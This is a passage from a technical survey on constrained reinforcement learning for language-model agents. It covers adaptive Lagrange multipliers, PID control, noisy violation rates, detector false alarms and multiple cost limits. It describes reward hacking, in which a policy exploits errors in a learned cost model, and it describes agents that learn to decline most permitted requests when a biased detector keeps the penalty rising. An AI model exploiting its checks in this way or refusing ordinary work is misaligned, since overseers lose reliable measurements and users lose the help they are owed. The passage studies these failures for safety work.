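- The derivative term uses D, the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. It can raise λ while the cost is still below the limit but climbing.

Suppose the trainer adds a proportional term with K_P = 5 to the disk example. While the agent deletes directly, the term adds 0.25 to λ. When the agent switches to checking, the term becomes −0.20, so λ drops by 0.45 at once. The integral term alone would need about 22 updates to fall that far.

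### Comparing fixed and updated multipliers on simulated robots

Spoor and colleagues tested the basic update and PID control on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated-robot benchmarks. In four tasks, a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a walking or hopping robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers trained all the policies with PPO for 35 million steps.

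The researchers first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, which gave them a curve of reward against cost for each task. From this sweep they picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task, and compared it with the two updated versions over ten random seeds. Counting up their 16 combinations of task and limit gives the following:

| Multiplier | Highest reward within the limit | Average cost over the limit |
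|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the sweep | 2 | 7 |
| Basic update | 7 | 4 |
| PID | 6 | 7 |

(In the remaining combination, all three methods exceeded the limit.) The basic update never exceeded the limit by more than 11%. PID sometimes exceeded it by much more, with an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10 on one navigation task.

The fixed multiplier did poorly even though the researchers chose it using a sweep of 25 values. On one task, its average cost was only 4.75, well below the limit of 25. Costs varied so much between seeds that the researchers couldn't identify the right value precisely from the sweep. An adaptive multiplier can correct for this imprecision during the run.

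The comparison is a weak test of PID control because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. At that setting, a cost 20 above the limit adds 0.002 to λ through the proportional term, while useful multipliers lay between 0.1 and 10. So on the navigation tasks, at least, the controller was almost just an integral term with a small step.

PID results also depend heavily on the set-up. Spoor and colleagues compared PID with the basic update on a goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 25. PID earned more reward (24.7 against 22.8) but exceeded the limit by nearly 6. Belouadah and colleagues ran the two methods on a similar task with the same limit. PID had an average cost of 25.1 but earned a reward of only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the basic update. PID control may reduce oscillation, but the trainer has to tune it for each task.

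A method can also meet the limit on average and still exceed it in a single run. On one speed-limited task with a cost limit of 25, PID had a mean cost of 16.8 across seeds and a standard deviation of 28.3. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. A developer who can afford only one large run has good reason to do so.

### When most batches contain almost no violations

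The robots in these tasks incur some cost in most episodes, but the algorithm has far fewer violations to measure when a tool-using agent's violation rate is limited to 1%.

Suppose the limit on the violation rate is 1%, the true rate is 2%, and each batch has 64 rollouts. The chance that a batch contains no violations is 0.98^64, or 27%. After each such batch λ falls, although the agent is exceeding its limit. The opposite error is equally common when the true rate is 0.5%. In that case 27% of batches contain at least one violation, and even one in 64 rollouts gives a measured rate of 1.6%, so λ rises although the agent is within its limit.

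The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n rollouts. At p = 2%, a batch of 64 gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points takes about 3,100 rollouts, or 49 batches.

The basic update tolerates some of this noise because λ adds up all past measurements, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true rate is 2%, the chance that λ is below its starting value is 27% after one batch but about 3% after ten, provided λ doesn't hit zero along the way. Noise does the most damage when the true rate is close to the limit, or when η is so large that a few unlucky batches can change the agent's behaviour.

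PID control loses some of this protection. In the disk example, one extra violation in a batch of 64 changes the integral term by 0.008 and the proportional term by 0.08. The derivative term is worse because it responds to rises in cost but not to falls. Even if the true rate stays at 2%, chance alone makes D average about 0.9 percentage points per update, so the term pushes λ up.

### Old, unfinished and uninformative rollouts

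Long rollouts make cost measurements scarcer and older. Collecting 3,100 episodes takes far more computation when each has dozens of tool calls than when each is a single chat reply. If the trainer updates the policy while long rollouts are still running, the costs it receives from them reflect an earlier policy. Costs that are ten updates old would extend the delay in the disk example from 20 updates to 30, and λ would peak at 1.88 instead of 1.63.

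Unfinished episodes can also distort the average. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trains simulated cars with a version of PPO that updates the multiplier using costs from completed episodes only. This doesn't bias the average if unfinished episodes are as safe as completed ones, but long agent runs may well be riskier. Suppose 80% of an agent's runs finish within the turn limit and 0.25% of those do harm, while the other 20% would do harm 5% of the time if they could continue. The overall rate is 1.2%, above a limit of 1%, but the multiplier falls because its update uses only the 0.25% rate from completed runs.

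A trainer could try to get more information from each rollout by scoring danger before any harm occurs. Tetteh and Fleming did this with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description. They scored each frame against descriptions of an imminent crash and added the average score to the multiplier's update. On a simulated race track, the scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, and the extra term had a negligible effect on the multiplier.

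In the hardest of the three traffic settings, the full method lowered the share of episodes with a cost above four times the limit from 31.6% to 19.4%. Most of the drop probably came from another part of the method, a reward bonus for frames that matched descriptions of good driving. The drop is also hard to interpret because two sets of runs with the same configuration differed by 8.2 points in that setting. The cars also drove less. In 28.6% of episodes they incurred no cost and earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% under the standard method.

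### When the detector raises false alarms

Averaging over more rollouts removes random error but not bias. Suppose a detector catches every real violation but also flags 2% of safe trajectories. If the true violation rate is q, the measured rate is

q + 0.02(1 − q),

which is at least 2% even for an agent that never does any harm. With a limit of 1%, the measured excess is always at least one percentage point, so λ keeps rising for as long as training continues.

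As the multiplier λ grows, the agent learns to avoid whatever triggers the detector, including harmless tool calls that resemble dangerous ones, and may eventually decline most requests. Its measured cost will still exceed the limit unless false alarms become rarer.

In the disk example, λ grows slowly, by 0.005 per update with η = 0.5. It can grow much faster under a multiplicative rule such as Safe RLHF's, where the step in ln λ is proportional to λ. With Safe RLHF's learning rate of 0.04, a starting value of 1 and a constant excess of 0.5, the rule as written takes λ past 1,000 within about 55 updates.

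Real detectors can wrongly flag far more than 2% of safe responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. The model caught all 534 unsafe ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. This is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' own tests, in which their cost models gave 85% to 96% of responses the correct sign, so the versions or test conditions may have differed. The replacement model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, trained on the same data, flagged only 22 of the safe responses, but that is still 4.7%, too high to meet a 1% limit on flagged responses.

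If the trainer knows the false-alarm rate, it can raise the limit to compensate. With 2% false alarms, a true violation rate of 1% is measured as 2.98%, so 2.98% becomes the threshold. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.25 points takes about 3,100 trajectories known to be safe, and the estimate can go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. Missed violations make the measured rate too low. If a detector misses half of them and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 2% would be measured as 1%, and λ would stop rising.

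### Moving averages, smaller steps and caps

A moving average can reduce noise in the measured cost before it is used to update the multiplier. Safe RLHF uses one, and the PID controller that Spoor and colleagues tested smooths its proportional term this way. Smoothing also adds delay. An exponential moving average that keeps 96% of its old value at each update reduces the noise as much as pooling 49 batches, but the measurements in it are 24 updates old on average. In the disk example, that would more than double the 20-update lag that causes the overshoot. Because the integral term already averages the measurements, smoothing makes most sense for the proportional and derivative terms.

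Smaller steps for λ reduce its noise and overshoot, but a short run may end before λ is large enough to affect the policy. The trainer can reduce this delay by starting λ near a penalty estimated from the untrained model's rollouts.

A cap stops λ from growing indefinitely when the policy cannot meet the cost limit, but λ acts as a fixed penalty once it reaches the cap. If the multiplier for a safety cost stays at its cap, the trainer should check the detector and the cost limit before raising the cap.

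Normalized multipliers, such as softmax weights, keep the update from growing with λ, but a biased detector still drives the weight on reward towards zero.

### LACONIC: a limit on answer length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used an adaptive multiplier to shorten the answers of mathematical reasoning models. The limit is an average of B tokens per answer, and the update is

λ ← λ + η(L̄ / B − 1), kept between 0 and a cap,

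where L̄ is the batch's average length. The policy trains with GRPO on the reward minus λ times a cost, max((L − B)/B, 0), which is zero for any answer within the budget.

The researchers first tried (L − B)/B as the cost, without the maximum, as the Lagrangian calls for. Whenever λ was above zero, this version rewarded the model for making short answers even shorter. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 550 tokens, training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and the average answer shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, but a tool-using agent training on live systems might do damage during such a collapse. A learned cost that can be negative, like Safe RLHF's, could cause the same failure, though a yes/no harm cost can't because it never falls below zero.

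Training with the corrected cost and a budget of 2,000 tokens cut the output of another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, from 5,176 tokens per answer to 2,462 on four mathematics benchmarks, and lowered its accuracy from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO, with no length cost but the same 4,000-token cut-off during training, cut the output to 3,484 tokens and lowered accuracy to 48.4%. On an 8-billion-parameter model with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the method used 46% fewer tokens than GRPO and was 2.8 percentage points less accurate.

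Liu and colleagues also compared the adaptive multiplier with fixed ones on DeepScaleR, using a budget of 1,000:

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

This is better evidence for adaptation than Safe RLHF's comparison with seven fixed weights. The adaptive run produced more accurate and far shorter answers than the run at 0.01, and a fixed value between 0.01 and 0.05 would probably have been even less accurate than 0.01. The adaptive run may have done better because its multiplier could penalize length heavily early in training, then fall once answers fit the budget, letting the model recover accuracy. However, the results don't include the spread across repeated runs.

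The step size η hardly affected the results. With a budget of 1,500, values from 0.001 to 0.01 all gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Halving the cap at the largest step size also made almost no difference.

That robustness may not carry over to rare harm, which is much harder to measure than length. Every answer has a length, so every rollout adds information. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, the average length estimated from a batch of 64 would have a relative standard error of about 6%, compared with 88% for a 2% violation rate.

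Even so, the average answer length on the benchmarks exceeded the budget in every DeepScaleR run. One likely reason is that training counted at most 4,000 tokens per answer, while the tests allowed 32,000, so the multiplier was updated using smaller overruns than the finished model produced. The test questions also differed from the training questions, and the hardest benchmark had the longest answers.

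Like Lamb and colleagues, Liu and colleagues capped λ so that a correct answer, even one over budget, never scores below a wrong answer within budget. That cap would usually be too low if the constrained cost were harm.

### Corrections that take effect at once

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost, with a weight ρ. The effective price of cost is then

max(0, λ + ρ(Ĉ − d)),

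so the price changes as soon as the cost does, while λ adapts more slowly in the background. The extra part works like the proportional term in PID control. With ρ = 5, it would add the same 0.25 to the disk-space agent's price while the agent deletes directly.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to stabilize a method in which a neural network outputs a separate multiplier for every state. Such a network could assign large multipliers to dangerous states and small ones elsewhere. But it can also assign large multipliers to safe states that resemble dangerous ones, or lose large multipliers that are still needed as the policy changes. The method raises ρ whenever violations stay too large, up to a maximum that prevents exploding gradients. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave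 and cost is convex in the policy, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

*CSPO* applies its correction only above the limit and scales it to how quickly the cost responds to changes in the policy. If g is the excess cost and ∇g its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the smallest parameter change that removes the excess is, to a first approximation,

−g ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

The method is designed to remove a fraction α of the excess cost g, so the effective multiplier is λ + α · g / ‖∇g‖² while the agent is over the limit. The correction is smaller where a small parameter change has a large effect on cost, which makes overshooting less likely.

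Belouadah and colleagues compared *CSPO* with eleven other methods on nine simulated-robot tasks, using five seeds. *CSPO* earned the most reward within the limit on all four navigation tasks, though its lead over the basic update was sometimes small. On a running task, PID control also stayed within the limit and earned more reward than *CSPO* (2,798 versus 2,008). They used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running and walking, so *CSPO* needs some tuning too.

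They also acknowledge that the scaling relies on accurate cost gradients, which become noisy when costs are sparse. This is a serious weakness for an agent that rarely violates its constraints, because a batch with no violations gives no estimate of ∇g, and a batch with one violation gives an estimate based on a single trajectory.

Any correction that acts only above the limit also makes the agent more cautious when measurements are noisy. Suppose the true violation rate is exactly 1%, equal to the limit. In batches of 64, the measured excess, counting shortfalls as zero, averages 0.53 percentage points. The agent is therefore penalized even though its true rate doesn't exceed the limit, and training pushes that rate below 1%. A trainer worried about irreversible harm may accept this, but the stated limit is no longer the rate at which the penalty stops.

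### A fixed penalty above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* does without an adaptive multiplier. It maximizes

J_R − λ · max(J_C − d, 0)

with λ fixed, so cost counts only while its average is above the limit. The paper proves that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max / ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Suppose the best policy went over by more than ε. Its penalized score would then be below R_max − λε, which is zero or less. A policy within the limit pays no penalty and scores at least zero, so it would have been better. The last step assumes that the safe policy's reward isn't negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the penalty has to be twice as large.

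In the disk example, with rewards from 0 to 1, this bound calls for a λ of 100 to keep the excess below 0.01, but any λ above 1.11 would remove the excess entirely. With a limit of 0.05, such a penalty also makes the 44% mixture of deleting and checking the only optimal policy, which an ordinary Lagrangian cannot do. Even a very large λ wouldn't make declining every request optimal, because the penalty applies only to cost above the limit.

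These advantages depend on measuring the average cost accurately. With 64 rollouts and a limit of 1%, a single violation puts the measured rate at 1.6% and switches the penalty on. The penalty is off only when a batch has no violations, and then there is nothing to penalize. The method therefore amounts to an ordinary fixed penalty, however far the agent's true violation rate is below the limit. With this limit and λ = 100, the disk-space agent would learn to decline everything. To avoid this, the trainer has to base the switch on many more than 100 rollouts, or on a moving average, which adds delay.

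The paper's experiments used 7-billion-parameter chat models. In one test on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, a multiplier λ tuned between 3 and 10 left many answers unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, the cost model scored every answer as safe, but many answers were less helpful. Because the tuned λ never went above 10, the test mainly compares a small penalty with a large one.

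Another test varied the cost model and the training objective separately, with people judging the answers:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

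Replacing the cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by 11.3 points, compared with 6.3 for changing the objective alone. It is therefore probably better to fix an unreliable detector before adjusting the multiplier. Making both changes raised the share by 29.6 points, much more than the sum of the separate gains, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers built their evaluation prompts alongside the new classifier's training data, so the results may overstate how well that classifier works.

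### Updates without a stored multiplier

Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update. It looks for the new policy with the highest predicted reward, while requiring that the current measured cost plus the predicted change not exceed the limit. The new policy must also stay within a trust region, the area around the old policy where the predictions should be accurate. Because no multiplier carries over from one update to the next, past violations can't build up and cause an overshoot.

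Belouadah and colleagues note that methods of this kind need heavy computation with the Fisher matrix, which describes how the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. This is a considerable obstacle for language models, which have billions of parameters. Their predictions are also only approximate. In the *CSPO* experiments, constrained policy optimization ended with an average cost above the limit of 25 on at least four of the nine tasks, including 33.3 on one.

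This method handles rare violations worse than the basic update does. If a batch of 64 happens to contain no violations, the algorithm estimates that the agent is a full percentage point under its 1% limit and can allow more violations in exchange for reward. The basic update would lower λ only slightly after the same batch, because λ also reflects all earlier batches.

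## Constraining several reward and cost models at once

An agent with access to files, email and a payment card can destroy data, leak it, overspend or tell the user something false. The right limits depend on the task. *LCO* (2026) has a language model write three to five safety constraints for each task before the agent acts, such as not deleting protected files. With a list like this, a trainer can add the costs under one limit or give each cost its own limit and multiplier. The evidence on this choice comes mainly from chat, questions about images and a simulated clinic. None of the studies below trained an agent whose tool calls could destroy a user's data.

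### What a summed cost hides

Suppose a trainer counts each small overspend and each data leak as one unit of cost, and limits the average total to 0.10.

| Agent | Runs with a small overspend | Runs with a data leak | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 0.21 |
| After training | 5% | 4% | 0.09 |

The trained agent meets the limit but leaks data four times as often as before. Counting a leak as ten overspends would catch this case, because the sum would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. Even then, the agent could offset each extra leak by avoiding ten overspends.

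The more frequent violation also dominates the training signal. If the untrained agent's overspends and leaks are independent, the summed cost correlates at 0.97 with overspending and only 0.24 with leaks.

In the simulated clinic of Chen and colleagues, a single safety cost covers two kinds of error. It is 1 whenever the agent ends a consultation by treating a patient who needed a specialist or referring one who didn't. Of the 485 test patients, 201 needed a referral, so an agent that never referred anyone would miss all of them and have an average safety cost of 0.41. The agent trained with constraints made the wrong decision 49% of the time, so it was less safe than that agent by this measure. Chen and colleagues report the two errors separately, but the multiplier depended only on their sum.

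### One multiplier per limit

The alternative is to measure each cost separately and give it its own multiplier, which is adjusted using only that cost and its limit. In the example, a 1% limit on leaks would raise the leak multiplier after training, however little the agent overspent. If the best policy stays below a limit, that limit's optimal multiplier is zero, so the multipliers also show which limits reduce the agent's reward.

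Separate limits make rare harms visible but don't make them easier to measure. If leaks occur in 0.1% of runs, about 94% of batches of 64 runs contain none.

### Two limits that no policy can meet

Take the disk-space agent again, with a limit of 0.5% on harm and a new limit of 20% on declined requests. (The last column adds the harm rate to one hundredth of the decline rate.)

| Route | Reward | Harm | Declined | Harm + declined/100 |
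|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete directly | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Check first | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Decline | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.01 |

The agent can keep its harm rate to 0.5% or decline only 20% of requests, but it can't do both. Reducing harm to 0.5% requires declining half of all requests, and declining only 20% leaves the harm rate at 0.8% or higher.

During training, the harm multiplier climbs while the agent checks every time, because 1% is above the limit. Once that multiplier passes 90, the agent starts declining. When it declines more than 20% of requests, the second multiplier rises and pushes it back towards checking. Checking and declining score the same when

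λ_harm = 90 + 100 λ_declined,

so the two multipliers keep climbing together, with the harm multiplier rising 100 times as fast. Neither ever settles.

The ratio of 100 also proves that the limits conflict. Every route scores at least 0.01 in the last column, so every mixture of routes does too. A policy that met both limits would score at most 0.005 + 0.20/100 = 0.007.

A faulty detector or a single unreachable limit can also make a multiplier climb forever. To distinguish these causes from a conflict between limits, the trainer can drop one limit and train again. If the limits conflict, the remaining multiplier settles. In this example, it settles at 90 when only the harm limit remains.

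Waiting for the multipliers to diverge can be too slow a way to detect a conflict between the limits. With η = 0.5, the harm multiplier takes about 35,600 updates to climb from 1.11 to 90. Training on the two costs without the task reward exposes the conflict sooner because the multipliers don't first have to outweigh the reward. Capping the multipliers hides the conflict. With both capped at 50, this agent would check every time and stay at 1% harm, so the caps would determine which limit it breaks.

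### What the designer can change

The simplest fix is to loosen a limit. The designer could raise the harm limit to 0.8%, raise the decline limit to 50%, or set the two limits to 0.7% and 30%. Each additional 0.1 percentage points of harm reduces declined requests by 10 percentage points, and the designer has to decide whether that is a good trade.

A better tool could avoid this trade-off. If the agent could move folders to a recoverable trash area, and doing so halved the harm from checking, to 0.5%, the agent could meet both limits without declining anything.

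The designer can also keep one limit and minimize the other cost. With declines limited to 20%, the lowest harm rate this agent can achieve is 0.8%.

Another option is to let training loosen the limits. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own constraint and learn how far to relax it, with a user-set penalty on relaxation. They tested this in supervised fine-tuning of small language models, with constraints on safety, function calling and length. The method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. Designers should be wary of using it to prevent irreversible harm, because the optimization determines which requests get the weaker limits.

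The clinic example shows why giving an agent more information can be better than loosening the limits. The agent could avoid missed referrals by referring everyone, or needless referrals by referring no one, but to keep both errors low it must be able to tell which patients need a referral. The untrained models mostly traded one error for the other. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3% of needed referrals and needlessly referred 71.8% of the other patients, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77.1% and needlessly referred 13.4%.

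Diagnostic tests can help an agent tell patients apart, but Chen and colleagues limited spending on them to an average of $100 per consultation. Their constrained agent spent $435, barely less than the $445 before training. It also far exceeded its safety limit of zero. With that limit, the safety multiplier could only rise towards its cap of 6. The 7-billion-parameter model may have been too weak or undertrained, so these results don't prove that the limits conflict.

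### Keeping reward models within their reliable range

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of several constraints on a language model. The constraints were meant to stop training from pushing reward model scores too high, rather than to prevent harm. A reward model only approximates what people want, and beyond some point a higher score goes with worse output, a problem known as overoptimization.

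The task was for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. The reward combined two scores. METEOR measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same type, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety instead of using human ratings. They chose these measures because overoptimization would show up in them, not because they matched human preferences.

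To find where each score stopped being useful, they trained GPT-2 on one score at a time with no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the turning point a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation results as a function of both scores. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points found separately, so how far training can safely push one score depends on the other. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

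They compared five methods:

| Method | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| PPO | The highest weighted sum of the two scores, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | The smallest squared distance from both proxy points, with fixed weights |
| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum, with neither score above its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | The least change from the starting model, with both scores at or above their proxy points |
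| ξ-PPO | The least change from the starting model, with both scores exactly at their proxy points |

In ξ-PPO, if a score overshoots its proxy point, its multiplier becomes negative and training pushes the score back down.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that μ-PPO lost ground because its intent score kept rising past the proxy point. All-PPO kept both scores below their limits but did worse, which they attribute to unstable training. In one of its runs, the multipliers swung widely. They had tuned the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT over ten runs each, the same number they needed to find the proxy points, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

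Setting the thresholds 10% lower made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower score, and setting them 10% higher also hurt performance. The jointly fitted proxy points worked better than the two found separately. When trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, whose fixed weights suited the shorter run.

They also searched for thresholds within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method, which repeatedly replaces the worst of a few candidates. This saved a lot of computation, but some candidates paired a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The model effectively couldn't achieve both, and training toward them could waste most of a run. The researchers therefore started the search near the untrained model's scores and limited each attempt to an eighth of the training steps.

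This small demonstration used one old model, one task and two scores. Every version also needs some access to the true measure of quality, which is usually expensive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, repeating the search several times and keeping the most conservative proxy point.

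### When a learned cost goes very low

A harm limit is the most harm the designer will accept, and less is always better. A proxy point is the value beyond which a score stops being trustworthy, and the best score is at that point. An equality constraint makes sense for a proxy point, but if it were applied to real harm, an agent that did less harm than the target would get a negative multiplier and learn to do more.

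A learned cost needs both an upper and a lower limit. It has to stay below the harm threshold, but a very low value may mean the agent has found behaviour that the cost model misjudges. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization leads a policy to systematically exploit small errors in a learned score once the policy leaves the range where the score is reliable.

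The chat-model comparison by Peng and colleagues fits this pattern. Beaver-v1 had a lower average cost than SACPO, but GPT-4 rated fewer of its answers as safe. The models differed in other ways, so overoptimization is only one possible explanation.

A trainer can clip the cost from below, as RePO does at zero, so that reducing it further brings no benefit. An adaptive multiplier gives some of the same protection because it falls when the cost is below its limit, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the cost down.

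Neither remedy is enough, because maximizing reward under a learned limit also favours useful but harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The trainer has to keep labelling outputs from the current policy and retraining the cost model to catch these answers, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. For a tool-using agent, a program that inspects what happened can provide some of those labels.

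### Graded harm in images and text

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that answer questions about images. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 categories of harm and ranks answers separately for helpfulness and safety. It also grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. Among safe answers, it grades a refusal that explains the risk higher than a bare refusal.

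Training a filter for harmful content on graded labels, rather than only safe and unsafe labels, raised its accuracy from 78% to 85% and cut the share of safe content it wrongly flagged from 47% to 20%.

The constraint makes less use of severity. As in Safe RLHF, the cost model learns only from rankings and safe/unsafe labels, and a single multiplier limits the average cost, so there is no separate limit on severe harm. The graded labels would allow separate limits, such as 5% for any harm, 1% for moderate or worse harm, and 0.1% for severe harm.

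Learning those extra costs might take a lot of data. With 5,000 labelled pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly but the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, they ranked 86.3% and 80.4% correctly, and the cost model gave 89.7% of answers the correct sign. A model for severe harm alone would have fewer harmful examples to learn from.

Ji and colleagues found that the usual update of the multiplier λ could make training collapse, so they capped λ. In the training run they plot, λ quickly rose to the cap and stayed there while the model was still unsafe. It then oscillated while the cost was near the limit, and later fell to zero.

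They also compared adaptive and fixed multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive update, the model won about 70% of comparisons with the original model on both helpfulness and safety, regardless of the initial value of λ.

Safe RLHF-V won an average of 68% of comparisons with the original models for safety and 72% for helpfulness, across three models and five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on safety alone could improve safety more. On BeaverTails-V, PPO with only a safety reward won 95.7% of safety comparisons for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Safe RLHF-V won 57.9%. These win rates don't measure how often the trained models still gave severely harmful answers.

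### Minimizing spending under a reliability limit

If limits on spending and reliability conflict, a designer can keep the reliability limit and minimize spending instead of capping it. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, published at AAAI 2026.

The system answers questions with a small, cheap model and GPT-4o. In each round, the small model reasons and answers, sometimes after a Wikipedia search. GPT-4o then reads the reasoning and either agrees or briefly corrects it, so its output is short and costs little. A controller accepts the small model's answer, accepts GPT-4o's answer, or starts another round, up to a total of four. Reinforcement learning trains only the controller, which is a small neural network.

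The reliability limit uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. The controller takes every action whose probability is at least κ, so a lower κ gives a larger set. For a target of 90%, κ must fall after a miss and rise one ninth as far after a success, so it settles when one question in ten is a miss. The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would shrink the set after a miss. Like a multiplier, κ responds to measured violations, but it changes which actions the system takes rather than changing the reward.

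The table gives the total cost in US cents for 200 test questions. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. CPO is constrained policy optimization, here with the answer sets calibrated after training. UALA uses fixed thresholds on GPT-4o's uncertainty.

| Questions and small model | New method | CPO, calibrated afterwards | UALA |
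|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 7.9 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

All of these runs had measured reliability between 89% and 93%. Si and colleagues summarize the saving as up to 30%, but in their individual results the saving compared with calibrated CPO ranges from 11% to 64%.

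A question counted as a success if any of the returned answers was correct, and the system returned about two or three per question on average. A reliability of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of answers were correct. Questions that no sequence of actions could answer correctly also counted as successes. If 15% of questions were of that kind, a reliability of 90% would mean that the returned set contained the correct answer for only 75% of questions.

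The method also suits harmless answers better than tool calls, because a system can show the user two answers to choose from but can't carry out two conflicting actions, such as deleting a folder and keeping it.

### Few tests with several learned costs

Recent methods for language models often allow any number of constraints. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that uses a separate advantage and multiplier for each constraint. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) prove that the final policy, not just the average over training, approaches the optimum. Their proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint at once with some margin, so it doesn't cover conflicting constraints.

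Their multiplier update replaces the latest excess g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1). Summed over training, this counts the current excess once more on top of the running total, and that extra term acts like the proportional term in PID control. With deliberately large steps, the update met the safety limit, while the standard method became less safe. But the experiment used only one reward model and one cost model, both from Safe RLHF.

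Other work from 2026 also relies on a single learned cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a unified cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* searches for a single multiplier. Researchers who set several limits have usually worked with costs that a program can measure, as in the arithmetic tests by Girgis and colleagues and the work by Lamb and colleagues, which uses a separate multiplier for each budget. Language-model experiments with three or more learned costs, each with its own limit, appear rare.

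Results with one learned cost model may not hold for several, because their errors add up. If four cost models each wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses, and their errors were independent, at least one of them would flag about 34% of safe responses. An agent trained under all four limits could become much more cautious than an agent trained under any one of them.

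## Checking whether the trained agent meets the limit

A training run can end with its measured cost under the limit and still produce an agent that breaks it. The detector may have missed harm, or the saved checkpoint may come from the unsafe half of a swing in the multiplier. The trainer therefore needs an acceptance test that doesn't rely on the training measurements:

1. Pick one checkpoint. Before running anything, write down the violation limit, the confidence level, the number of runs, how many violations to allow and the lowest acceptable completion rate.
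2. Draw requests that played no part in training, in the proportions expected in use. Give the agent the tools and instructions it will really have.
3. Run it in a sandbox with every automatic cut-off and filter removed.
4. Score the runs with a detector that training never used.
5. Accept the agent only if the upper confidence bound on its violation rate is within the limit and it completes enough tasks.

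### What to measure

The test has to run without a filter and count what the agent tries to do, as Lamb and colleagues did when they measured budget compliance with no cut-off. If the agent will work behind a filter, a second test with the filter on measures the agent and filter together.

The test needs a new detector because the agent may have learned to exploit the mistakes of the one used in training. For the disk-space agent, the tester can plant files, keep a private list of the ones that matter, and compare the disk before and after each run. Where harm is a matter of judgement, people have to read a sample of the transcripts.

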